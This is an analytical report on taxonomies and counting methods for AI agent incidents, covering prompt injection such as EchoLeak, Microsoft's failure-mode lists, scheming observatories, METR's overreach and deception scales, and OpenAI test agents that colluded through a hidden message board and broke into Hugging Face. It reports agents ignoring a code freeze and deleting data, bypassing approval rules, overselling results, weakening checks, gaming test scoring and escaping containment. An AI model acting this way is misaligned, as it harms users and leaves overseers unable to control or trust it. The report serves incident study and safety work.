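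System factors can be hard to establish, even for the developer. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made the model GPT-4o excessively flattering. Although OpenAI had all the training records, it could only suggest that several changes had combined badly after each had looked beneficial on its own.

An appendix to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* divides the subtypes into 46 specific factors. The paper reports no test of whether coders agree, and the aviation studies suggest that they would agree much less on the 46 factors than on the three links.

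### What the evidence for EchoLeak leaves open

The paper applies the scheme to EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that an attacker could exploit by email.

| Link | What public accounts support | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| System | Copilot's scaffolding neither filtered out the email nor stopped the private data from leaving | How those defences worked |
| Contextual | Copilot could read an inbox in which an attacker had placed instructions | Which wordings would have succeeded |
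| Cognitive | Copilot followed the instructions | Whether it mistook them for the user's request or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway |

The right fix depends on which cognitive error Copilot made, which is still unknown. If it failed to distinguish the attacker's text from the user's, labelling outside text more clearly might have helped. If it distinguished them but followed the attacker's instructions anyway, clearer labels would have helped little, and Microsoft would have needed to change how the model ranks instructions. A check on outgoing data could have limited the damage in either case.

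To choose between these explanations, investigators would need logs showing the email, the intermediate prompts and Copilot's output, along with any written reasoning. They would also need documentation of the old defences and a change log for the new ones to judge Microsoft's repair. Public collections contain almost none of these records.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan recommend that an incident report contain the exact model version, a redacted log and a description of each tool. Developers would keep the complete logs and training records for investigators who ask. But those logs could be gone if an investigation began two months after a failure. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Anthropic kept organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing.

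### Microsoft's list of failure modes

Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, sorts agent failures by type. Its *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, April 2025) describes 27 failure modes. Sixteen concern security, such as an attacker planting false entries in an agent's memory, and eleven concern safety, such as an agent misreading an instruction. Ten of the 27 are unique to agents, and the other 17 also affect other AI systems but matter more in agents.

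The red team based its list on its own tests, reviews by colleagues across Microsoft, and interviews with outside developers. It also considered systems that nobody had built yet. Microsoft called the list "a first iteration" and expected to update it.

EchoLeak clearly belongs under "cross domain prompt injection", Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection. The Replit deletion could fit at least three categories. Bryan and colleagues illustrate "misinterpretation of instructions" with an agent that deletes a whole database table when the user wanted to remove one record. Their example of "prioritization leading to user safety issues" is an agent that deletes existing entries to make room for new ones. "Excessive agency" applies when an agent with too little direction takes a drastic step that nobody expected. Someone classifying the incident would need to know why Replit's agent ran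 the commands to choose between these categories, and the only explanation is the agent's own, which is unreliable.

### What changed after a year

Version 2.0 followed in June 2026. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* gives four reasons for the revision:

- Open-source agents spread quickly. An audit of one of them, OpenClaw, found 512 vulnerabilities shortly after its launch in January 2026, and its marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins.
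- The Model Context Protocol (MCP) became the standard way to connect models to outside tools. In 2025 the public list of software flaws gained 99 entries for MCP-related software.
- Agents that operate a computer through its screen moved from research into products.
- The red team had spent a year testing agents in use. The results confirmed some of its predictions, disproved others and revealed failures it had not expected.

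The revision added seven modes. In the table, the comparisons for goal hijacking and MCP abuse are Microsoft's own, and the other matches follow from the published definitions.

| New mode | What happens | Nearest mode in the 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A plugin, prompt template or tool description from outside contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour | Function compromise |
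| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's goal | Agent compromise |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or permissions, and another agent believes it | Agent impersonation |
| Computer use agent visual attack | Hidden text or an image on the screen gives the agent instructions | Cross domain prompt injection |
| Session context contamination | Something planted early in a session biases later steps | Memory poisoning |
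| MCP / plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the protocol, for example through a malicious tool description | Function compromise |
| Capability / architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, system prompt or approval rules | None |

The first version defines cross domain prompt injection to cover any data source an agent takes in, which would seem to include a screen. A coder in 2025 could therefore have recorded a visual attack under that older name, although Microsoft sees no meaningful precedent for visual attacks in the first version.

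A change like this calls for a crosswalk or recoding, and Microsoft's announcement mentions neither. Suppose testers recorded 30 cases of function compromise in the first year. In the second year, they recorded 10 such failures under that name, 12 as MCP abuse and 8 as supply chain compromise. Function compromise would appear to have fallen by two-thirds, although the total had not changed. If the red team still has its original test reports, it could recode a sample and publish the difference. Outsiders who used the 2025 list would have to recode their own records.

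The seven additions all describe attacks or things that help attackers, so an accident like Replit's could still go in any of the same three categories. The announcement also reports that testers found ways around human approval more consistently than they found any other weakness. That result comes from skilled attackers running tests they designed, so it can't show how often approval fails in ordinary use.

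The MCP category may become outdated fastest because it names a particular protocol. If developers move to another one, the category will stop getting new incidents even if attackers keep using the same trick. A general category for compromised tools, with a separate field for the protocol, would still cover those incidents, much as aviation's fuel category came to include exhausted batteries.

### Where the interaction broke down

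In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classify what went wrong between an agent and the people who used or encountered it. They started with 3,754 records from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, another public repository of AI incidents and controversies. They searched for 98 agent products, the repositories' "agentic" tag, and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they checked 950 candidates against the source reports and kept 695. They rejected 135 that didn't involve a real agent, 52 without an actual failure or harm, and 68 in which the failure didn't arise in the interaction.

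In a random sample of 280 records that the search had not picked up, 23 were qualifying incidents. At that rate, the 2,775 remaining records would contain about 228 more, so the 695 incidents may be only three-quarters of those that qualify in the two repositories. All 23 fitted the existing categories, which suggests that the missed incidents affect the counts more than the list of failure modes.

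The scheme has 12 modes in three stages, and one incident can have several.

| Stage and mode | Meaning | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **During interaction** | | | | |
| Unclear agent role | People don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 | 25 | 0.93 |
| Unclear provenance | They can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 184 | 40 | 0.92 |
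| Limited visibility | They can't see what the agent has done, is doing or will do | 19 | 19 | 0.85 |
| Insufficient control | They can't easily pause, redirect or restrict it | 45 | 36 | 0.85 |
| Boundary violation | The agent goes beyond what the user delegated | 170 | 91 | 0.89 |
| **When wrong** | | | | |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it has further effects | 114 | 38 | 0.80 |
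| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but too late to stop it | 6 | 54 | 0.91 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | Someone tries to stop the agent or take over and doesn't succeed | 25 | 17 | 0.91 |
| No effective repair | Nobody can undo or properly correct the result | 22 | 20 | 0.79 |
| **Over time** | | | | |
| Accumulated behavioral drift | The agent moves away from its role or the user's wishes | 43 | 13 | 0.74 |
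| Overextension of delegated authority | Permission for one purpose spreads to others | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |
| Unhealthy dependency | Users come to rely on the agent for support or judgement | 49 | 5 | 0.81 |

These counts describe what people reported, not how often agents fail, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the differences between them.

To derive the modes from the incidents, two of the researchers wrote a short description of the breakdown in each of 200 randomly chosen cases and grouped similar descriptions. The team then revised the categories in more than sixteen rounds, and after each round the two researchers recoded the 200 cases to check that the categories still worked. The team separated cases where users had no chance to act ("no timely intervention") from cases where users acted without effect ("intervention or handoff failure"). They merged cases where users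 didn't know what an agent could access into "boundary violation".

Sixteen rounds before publication cost far less than one afterwards, because nobody else had yet coded anything under the earlier versions.

### How far to trust the agreement

The same two researchers then coded 139 incidents independently, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.93. These are well above most of the kappas that aviation researchers found for specific human errors. But these coders had written the definitions together and discussed difficult cases through all those rounds. Volunteers working from the codebook alone would probably agree less, as self-taught coders did with the aviation system.

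The figures for rarer modes are also imprecise. Limited visibility occurs in 38 of the 695 incidents, so a sample of 139 would contain about eight. If each coder found eight and they agreed on seven, kappa would be 0.87; if they agreed on six, it would be 0.73. A larger sample that included extra cases of the rare modes would give more precise figures.

### Two bands of autonomy

Coders agreed most on autonomy, with a kappa of 0.95. Wang and colleagues used only two bands. In the low band, a person directs or takes part in the work and is involved in each of the agent's contributions. In the high band, the agent leads and acts on its own decisions, while the person delegates, approves or observes. Coders judged the role people actually had when the failure happened.

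The researchers wanted more detail, such as whether the agent needed approval, kept running in the background or could act outside one application. Incident reports rarely described these features consistently enough. The Agent Incident Registry assigned four levels from public sources but did not measure agreement.

The two-band scale lumps together quite different situations. An agent that shows its plan for approval and one that reports only when it has finished both count as high autonomy, though only the first gives its user a chance to prevent the harm. An agent that asks before every command is also hard to classify. Its user is involved at each step, which suggests the low band, but is approving what the agent proposes, which suggests the high one. A crosswalk from the registry's four levels to these two would need a rule for that case, and nobody could convert the two bands back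 into four without returning to the sources.

All 12 modes occur in both bands, though they take different forms. In a low-autonomy case of "no effective repair", Copilot's false accusations against a German journalist came back three days after Microsoft removed them. In a high-autonomy case, Google's Antigravity agent deleted a user's entire drive partition while clearing one project's temporary files, and the user could recover little of it.

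This is encouraging for a schema that has to last, but it is partly a result of which incidents the researchers collected. Low-autonomy incidents make up 453 of the 695 (65%), and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a collection with more autonomous agents might have produced different categories. The incidents also span 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are from the later years, so a difference between the bands may reflect newer products or changing press interest as much as autonomy.

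### Two deceptive prompts under the three schemes

Wang and colleagues count only actual failures or harm, so they would probably exclude EchoLeak, which researchers reported to Microsoft before any known theft. In the closest case in their collection, someone sent a financial firm's account-reconciliation agent a request that looked like routine administration, and the agent exported 45,000 customer records. The codes below are inferences from the definitions, except for the EchoLeak causes and the interaction mode for the financial firm.

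| Scheme | EchoLeak | Financial firm's agent |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | Weak filters on incoming text and outgoing data | No approval step before the export |
| Contextual factor | Hidden instructions in an email | A deceptive request, and access to customer records |
| Cognitive error | Understanding or decision-making | Probably understanding |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Cross domain prompt injection | Cross domain prompt injection if the request was in material the agent read, otherwise perhaps incorrect permissions |
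| Microsoft, 2026 | Cross domain prompt injection | Possibly goal hijacking |
| Interaction mode | Outside the scope | No timely intervention |

The financial case might change category between Microsoft's two versions, because a request disguised as routine work closely matches the new definition of goal hijacking. Its interaction mode doesn't include the deception. In another of Wang and colleagues' cases, an attacker used deceptive prompts to make a trading agent send away about $106,200 in cryptocurrency. They use it to illustrate "limited visibility", because nobody saw the queued instructions in time. Attacks would be filed under different modes, so anyone searching for them would need a separate field for whether an adversary was present.

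### The fields that repositories leave out

Wang and colleagues name five facts that the two repositories don't record:

- the agent's autonomy level
- how many actions came between the last human input and the harm
- whether there was an approval checkpoint
- whether anyone could undo the result
- who suffered the harm

The AI Incident Database's basic record names the allegedly harmed parties, and CSET's coders have recorded autonomy for some of its incidents. The basic record still has no information on safeguards, reversibility or the number of actions. Adding fields for these won't necessarily get them filled, because counting actions normally requires a log, and the Agent Incident Registry usually found too little information about safeguards and reversibility.

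The checkpoint field would also be more useful if it recorded whether a person had approved the specific action that caused the harm, not just whether a checkpoint existed. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. A rule required two people to approve changes to live systems, but Kiro bypassed it because it had inherited an engineer's access rights.

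### Choosing a scheme

A developer with complete logs will learn most from the causal chain, because each link points to a fix and to someone who could make it. After a prompt injection, for example, the developer can improve the filters, and the company using the agent can keep it away from untrusted websites. The chain is less suitable for statistics because some causes fit two links. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* advises analysts to choose whichever link best helps them find a remedy, so two careful investigators could follow the rules and still code the same cause differently.

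Collections that rely on public reports would do better with the interaction modes. To classify the Replit incident, a coder needs to know only that Lemkin had ordered a freeze and the agent changed the database anyway. Wang and colleagues call this "insufficient control". The label avoids the dispute over the model and the platform, and it still suggests a repair. The platform should enforce the freeze itself, because a ban typed into a prompt is only another instruction that the model may not follow. The label doesn't explain why the agent ignored Lemkin, which a developer would need to know to improve the model.

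The interaction modes also seem most likely to last. They don't refer to a particular technology, and they already cover systems as different as Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay and the coding agents of 2026. But no one outside the team has yet had to apply or revise them. They leave out failures that happen entirely between agents, and Wang and colleagues expect that agents acting for people with conflicting interests might require a new mode. The three links of the causal chain are similarly general, but the chain's list of system factors will probably change with training methods.

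Microsoft's list will need revising most often. That is reasonable for a red team, which has to test for the newest attacks, but it makes the list a poor basis for long-term data. Anyone who labels incidents with it should record the list's version with every label and keep a plain description of each attack so they can relabel it later.

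## Scoring severity and confidence to track agent misbehaviour

Reports on X (formerly Twitter) of AI systems deceiving or disobeying their users rose almost fivefold between October 2025 and March 2026, according to a British observatory that scores them. Its figures can't show whether the systems misbehaved more often, because they don't account for the growing use of AI agents. The observatory also gives each report a single score for both the strength of the evidence and the seriousness of the behaviour, so a report with better screenshots can score higher even if the behaviour was no worse. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, grades seriousness on two separate scales, but its 44 incidents come from too many kinds of source to show a trend. Another research team has measured how often coding agents misbehave, though only in the sessions it sampled.

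### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the prototype, which looks for scheming. The paper defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, those that differ from what the user or developer wants. The prototype also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, such as an agent openly ignoring an instruction. Most of these events did no serious harm, so "incident" is broader here than in collections that require harm.

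The team searched X for posts that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting deception, disobedience or alarm, and contained an image or a link to a shared chat. They then used language models for most of the filtering.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts collected, 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a fast, cheap model kept, with instructions to include borderline cases | 183,420 |
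| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at 5 or more out of 9 | 895 |
| Incidents left after merging duplicates and removing experiments | 698 |

To find duplicates, a program grouped posts with similar wording. It then merged groups that named the same product and the same action within 60 days, if their texts were similar enough. The team checked 14 viral incidents by hand. The program could wrongly merge reports from two users whose agents made the same mistake a few weeks apart, and such errors will become more common if more people use the same few agents.

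Posts on X can reveal an event within minutes, and they cover technical failures that journalists rarely report. The AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents that the observatory found. But X users are disproportionately technology professionals, so coding agents are probably over-represented. Many developers also can't post their employers' logs.

### One score for evidence and seriousness

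Claude Opus 4.6 scored each post against a written scale, summarised here.

| Score | Evidence | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | No credible sign of scheming | Irrelevant, or clearly an ordinary error |
| 2 | A claim with no transcript or screenshot | As claimed |
| 3 | Some, but other explanations are at least as likely | Ambiguous |
| 4 | Incomplete, or the context is unclear | Genuinely unusual |
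| 5 | Clear, but possibly partial or of doubtful credibility | Possibly minor |
| 6 | Strong | Limited in scope or severity |
| 7 | Strong and verifiable | Strategic over several steps, or notably covert |
| 8 | Strong and direct | More severe or strategic, or both misaligned and covert |

Scores up to 4 depend mainly on the evidence. At 6 and above, the evidence is always strong, and the score rises with the seriousness of the behaviour. A 5 can mean either a partial screenshot of something alarming or a complete one of something trivial. Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. For most of the collection, readers therefore can't tell from the score whether weak evidence or minor behaviour kept it low.

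A post claiming that an agent had wiped a company's servers would score 2 without a screenshot and drop out of the count. A clear screenshot of an agent changing one harmless setting without permission could score 5 or 6. Shaffer Shane and colleagues intend the score as a guide to what to investigate first, not as an absolute measure of severity or likelihood. Even for that purpose, the server claim might deserve attention before the harmless change.

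The score measures scheming rather than harm. The only 8 went to an agent that published a blog post shaming a volunteer who had rejected its code for matplotlib, a popular software library. Every other incident scored 7 or less, including one in which an agent was tricked into sending a stranger cryptocurrency tokens worth about $270,000. The second agent seems to have been gullible rather than devious, so its lower score makes sense for scheming, but would mislead anyone who read it as a measure of severity. The observatory's model scores each post separately for harm, but the count of 698 depends only on the scheming score.

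### Agreement on 52 posts

To test the scoring, two experts independently scored 52 posts. Their agreement was 0.70 on quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for ordered scales that penalises each disagreement by the square of the distance between the scores. The team then ran nine language models three times each and compared their scores with a consensus score, normally the average of the two experts' scores. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest kappa, 0.77, and its three runs agreed with one another almost perfectly (0.98).

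The higher figure doesn't prove that the model scores better than a person. The same caution applies to the similar test in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026).

There is a larger problem with using this statistic to support a count. The difference between a 4 and a 5 decides whether a post counts at all, but weighted kappa treats it as a very small disagreement. Suppose two coders score 100 posts:

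| Posts | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 irrelevant posts | 1 | 1 |
| 25 borderline posts | 5 | 4 |
| 25 borderline posts | 4 | 5 |

The average squared difference between their scores is 0.5. If someone paired coder A's scores with coder B's at random, it would be 6.375. So

weighted κ = 1 − 0.5 / 6.375 = 0.92.

This looks excellent, but the coders disagree on every borderline post about whether to count it. Ordinary kappa for "5 or more" against "less than 5" is −0.33, which is worse than chance. The observatory's coders surely did better, but a weighted kappa of 0.70 or 0.77 doesn't show how much better. Readers need the figure for agreement on that yes-or-no decision, because 516 incidents are exactly at the cut-off.

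The 52 posts were also chosen to include examples of each behaviour and posts with no sign of scheming. In the real data, only 895 of the 183,420 screened posts, about one in 200, scored 5 or more, so even a very low error rate could matter. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to one in 500 screened posts, about 367 of the 895 would be false alarms, and a test on 52 posts would probably miss the problem. The team told the model to choose the lower score when unsure, which should reduce this risk. People could check how well that worked by reviewing a random sample of the 895, along with some posts that scored 4.

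### What the fivefold rise can show

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the first and last 32 days of their data.

| | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | × 4.9 |
| Screened posts | 31,159 | 53,449 | × 1.7 |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | × 1.3 |
| Incidents per 10,000 screened posts | 21 | 60 | × 2.9 |

This comparison addresses the objection that people were simply talking more about AI misbehaving. If the extra posts had been like the earlier ones, incidents would have risen 1.7-fold, to about 111, instead of to 319. The rise in daily incidents is also far too large to be due to chance. The same model appears to have scored the whole period, so a change of model probably didn't cause the rise.

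But the comparison doesn't adjust for the number of agent sessions, which could have grown much faster than the number of posts about AI. The incidents averaged 2.0 a day in the first 32 days, 3.6 a day over the next three months and 10.0 a day in the last 32 days, so most of the increase came at the end. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, had come out in November, and developers released several new models for coding and other agent tasks in February. If agent use grew 2.9-fold over the period, it could explain the part of the increase that the growth in posts does not, even if agents misbehaved no more often per session. Growth of that size seems plausible for a new kind of product, but there are no public figures to check it against.

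Dividing by screened posts could also overcorrect. Those posts are complaints about AI behaviour, so a real increase in misbehaviour would produce more of them. The correct adjustment for the volume of discussion might therefore be smaller than 1.7.

The cut-off score of 5 adds another uncertainty. If every incident had scored one point lower, only 182 of the 698 would have counted, a fall by a factor of 3.8. A similar upward shift could produce a large rise. For example, as developers moved to coding agents, they might have begun posting complete terminal screenshots instead of parts of conversations. Posts that would have scored 4 would then score 5, even if the agents behaved no worse. A shift of a whole point across all posts is unlikely, but a smaller one could still explain part of the increase. Charting only the incidents that scored 6 or more would help check this, though a 6 also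 requires stronger evidence than a 5.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say that the rise could reflect more capable models, wider use, different reporting habits or a greater tendency to scheme, and that measuring that tendency would require knowing how many interactions involved no scheming. Their data does support the narrower claim that credible-looking reports on X became much more common, both in number and as a share of complaints.

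### The counts after March

Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the counts from CLTR's August update. The table adds these to the earlier counts.

| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 13 November to 8 February | 314 | 3.6 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June | 158 | 5.3 |
| July | 306 | 9.9 |
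| 30 days to 7 August | 338 | 11.3 |

The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) emphasises that July's total was almost double June's, but July's daily average was about the same as in February and March. Only the 30 days to 7 August exceeded the earlier peak, which Sina puts at 10.5 a day in March. A chart that starts in June would show incidents almost doubling but hide that this was a recovery from a fall after March.

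Neither news report says which model scored the later posts, or whether the search terms and the cut-off stayed the same, so the June and July figures may not be comparable with those from March. A newer model that scored borderline posts as 5 rather than 4 slightly more often could change the total considerably. CLTR could check by dual coding a few hundred of the original posts.

The running total's start date is also uncertain. Sina reports 1,664 incidents by 9 August, which The News International treats as a total for 2026. If the figure instead continues the count from October 2025, 966 incidents were added in the 150 days after 12 March, or 6.4 a day, well below the rate in the paper's final weeks.

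According to The News International, researchers said a growing share of incidents showed more severe signs of deception. If they based this on the 0-to-9 score, stronger evidence could have contributed to the increase.

OECD's news monitor then classified a press article about the July figures as an incident and automatically generated an entry for it, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). This added one new record for a story about a trend covering more than 300 events, some of which may already have had their own records.

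### METR's scales of overreach and deception

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers cases in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions. METR grades each case for overreach (how far the agent went beyond its task) and for deception (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions). The observatory could give the same score to an agent that openly does far more than it was asked and to one that skips a small task and invents the results. METR would score the first high on overreach and low on deception, and the second low on overreach and high on deception.

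Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the behaviour. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Further up, it gets past routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

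These tiers may last longer than a list of behaviours because a new kind of misbehaviour doesn't need a new tier. Microsoft had to add seven failure modes to its list after about a year, whereas METR could grade an unfamiliar tactic by asking what would have stopped it. The answer also helps companies decide how to prevent misbehaviour. If most serious cases fall in a tier that routine monitoring would catch, companies should start by applying that monitoring to more of their agents.

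What counts as "routine" monitoring will change, though. Suppose a company reviews a sample of its agents' work in 2026 and automatically checks every command by 2028. The same act could fall into a lower tier in 2028 because the company's defences had improved. Each record should therefore describe the monitoring the grader had in mind, so that someone can regrade the incident later. This may be hard with public sources. METR notes that limited information makes many incidents difficult to grade, and the same problem affected the safeguards field in the Agent Incident Registry.

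Within each tier, METR uses Claude Opus 4.7 to make finer distinctions. The model rates overreach by how hard it would have been for a person to do the same thing, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably. Seven of the incidents involve Opus 4.7 itself, so a second model or a person should check those ratings for bias.

METR's collection can't show a trend because of where the incidents come from.

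| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models' capabilities | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared incidents anonymously | 2 |

METR found more than 100 cases of cheating in its own tests and included only the 18 it found most interesting, so these are probably more striking than the average case. Thirteen of the other incidents come from Anthropic's documentation of a single model, Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had described only three, the total would have fallen by almost a quarter with no change in the model. The number for each company mostly reflects how much it disclosed, and METR can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose. The collection is better suited to showing which kinds of behaviour have occurred and how much oversight they would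 have required.

### A sample with a denominator

Another group of researchers had a measure of exposure, which both collections lack. They searched 8,600 real coding-agent sessions, taken from the public dataset SWE-chat and from their own work, for two behaviours. "Overselling" means giving the user a falsely favourable picture of the work, for instance by saying tests passed when nobody had run them. "Monitor evasion" means weakening a check on the agent's work without the user's permission.

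Of the SWE-chat sessions, 1.8% contained severe overselling and 1.9% severe monitor evasion. One million similar sessions would include about 19,000 with severe monitor evasion. The observatory has found far fewer cases of scheming of all kinds, which suggests that few cases become public posts. But people who contribute their sessions to a public dataset may not be typical users, so the rates can't be applied to coding agents in general. The researchers also warn against comparing models, because each model's sessions came from a different, non-random part of the data.

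Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions using detailed written rules for each behaviour. The researchers developed those rules in several rounds:

- They ran them on 100 randomly chosen sessions, checked some of the cases marked severe and rewrote the rules.
- They compared the results with a small set of sessions that they had labelled by hand.
- They had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, make the strongest case against each severe finding and decide whether to overturn it.
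- They reviewed the disagreements between the two models and revised the rules again.

These checks mainly catch false alarms, and only the hand-labelled sessions could reveal severe cases that the judge missed. The judge must also mark a case as not severe when the transcript leaves its severity unclear. The published rates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, at least for sessions like these.

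Repeating the study each year could show a trend if the samples were comparable and large. In a hypothetical sample of 4,000 sessions, a rate of 1.9% would mean 76 severe cases, with a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points either way. A second sample of the same size would need a rate of roughly 2.5% before the rise was clearly more than chance. The researchers would also have to keep the same judge and rules, or use dual coding.

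### Separating severity from confidence

The transcript study keeps severity and confidence apart. The judge marks whether a behaviour occurred, whether that was a "tough call" and whether the behaviour was severe. The "tough call" mark applies only to the first question. Two of the study's examples show how this works:

| What the agent did | Occurred | Tough call | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got 16 empty replies from a faulty tool for questioning the user, then recorded decisions the user had never made | Yes | No | Yes |
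| Listed a menu link as "verified" on a page it couldn't see, though it had good reason to think the link was there | Yes | Yes | No |

The severity mark still combines flagrant behaviour and serious consequences, since either is enough for a case to count as severe. The invented decisions were flagrant but had almost no lasting effect, because the agent undid its work after the user objected. If severe cases became more common, separate marks would show whether agents were behaving more flagrantly or doing more damage.

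Confidence can change when nothing new has happened to the user. Suppose someone posts part of a conversation in which an agent deletes files, and shares the complete log a week later. The deletion was as serious on the first day as on the eighth, but on the observatory's scale the post could rise from 4 to 6. Across a whole collection, the same effect can produce a false trend:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
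|---|---|---|
| Posts about serious misbehaviour | 50 | 50 |
| Posts about minor misbehaviour | 100 | 100 |
| Share of posts with clear evidence | 20% | 60% |
| Posts that score 5 or more | 30 | 90 |

In this invented example, the count triples even though the number and severity of the events people posted about did not change. If severity and confidence had separate fields, an analyst would see that only the evidence had improved.

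Users also need different combinations of severity and confidence, so a single cut-off can't serve them all. An emergency team should look quickly at a grave claim even when the evidence is weak, because waiting for proof could allow serious harm. A researcher who wants to prove that a behaviour exists needs strong evidence, however minor the case.

Severity can also be confused with frequency. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, uses a five-level scale. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, while Level 4 combines widespread incidents with strategic concealment and measurable harm. A single agent that hid its actions and did measurable harm would fit Level 2 by frequency but Level 4 by severity. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places several incidents from the summer of 2026 at Level 2, including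 the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, even though it finds signs of deception and unauthorised acquisition of resources. A reader who saw only the level could easily think the events were mild.

Confidence would work better if it were derived from recorded facts about the evidence. A coder can usually tell whether a post contains a link to the original chat, a complete screenshot, a partial one or only a claim. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider shared links much harder to fake than screenshots. Another field could record whether the company or anyone else involved had confirmed the event. Analysts could then apply their own standard of evidence to incidents from every year.

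Separate fields take more work, and maintainers would need to test whether raters agree on each one. The observatory could start with the 516 incidents that scored 5 and record whether partial evidence, a doubtful source or minor behaviour kept each from scoring higher.

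## One event under several schemas: the 2026 Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The break-in is one of the best-documented agent incidents, but it is still hard to classify. It counts as one incident or about 700, depending on the counting rule. Hugging Face considered it an attack, while OpenAI considered it a failed test. OpenAI reported it to the European Union, but California officials said it fell below the state's reporting threshold.

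### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent attacks a vulnerable program and retrieves a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company ran the test in an isolated environment, with some safeguards turned off to measure the models' full ability. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use in a more restricted form, did the rest.

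METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents came to work together. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Some of the test tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. These agents found that they could leave messages for one another through a shared service for installing software, a use OpenAI had not intended. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

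Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they assumed in their written reasoning that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. The program made no such check. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training begin leaving one another messages, and an OpenAI team notices some of this |
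| 26–27 June | Agents take over the shared service; staff investigate an alert, find the message board and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the service offline, makes repairs and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and download four private code repositories and other private data |
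| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in by an AI agent of unknown origin |
| 19–21 July | An alert about activity on its own systems leads OpenAI to the connection, which it makes public |

### One incident or 700

| Counting rule | Records |
|---|---|
| One per event, as in the Agent Incident Registry | 1 |
| One per cluster of news articles, as in the OECD's monitor | At least 4 |
| One per organisation whose systems the agents compromised | At least 2: Hugging Face and OpenAI |
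| One per agent that took part | About 700 |

The OECD's monitor has four entries related to the break-in. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) appeared on 21 July, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) on 25 July, and *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) on 28 July. The fourth, *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), dates from 19 August and covers OpenAI's two-week pause in developing and testing advanced models. The monitor's four-day limit on adding articles to an event probably explains most of the duplication. A heavily covered event will therefore tend to produce more entries than an obscure one that did the same damage.

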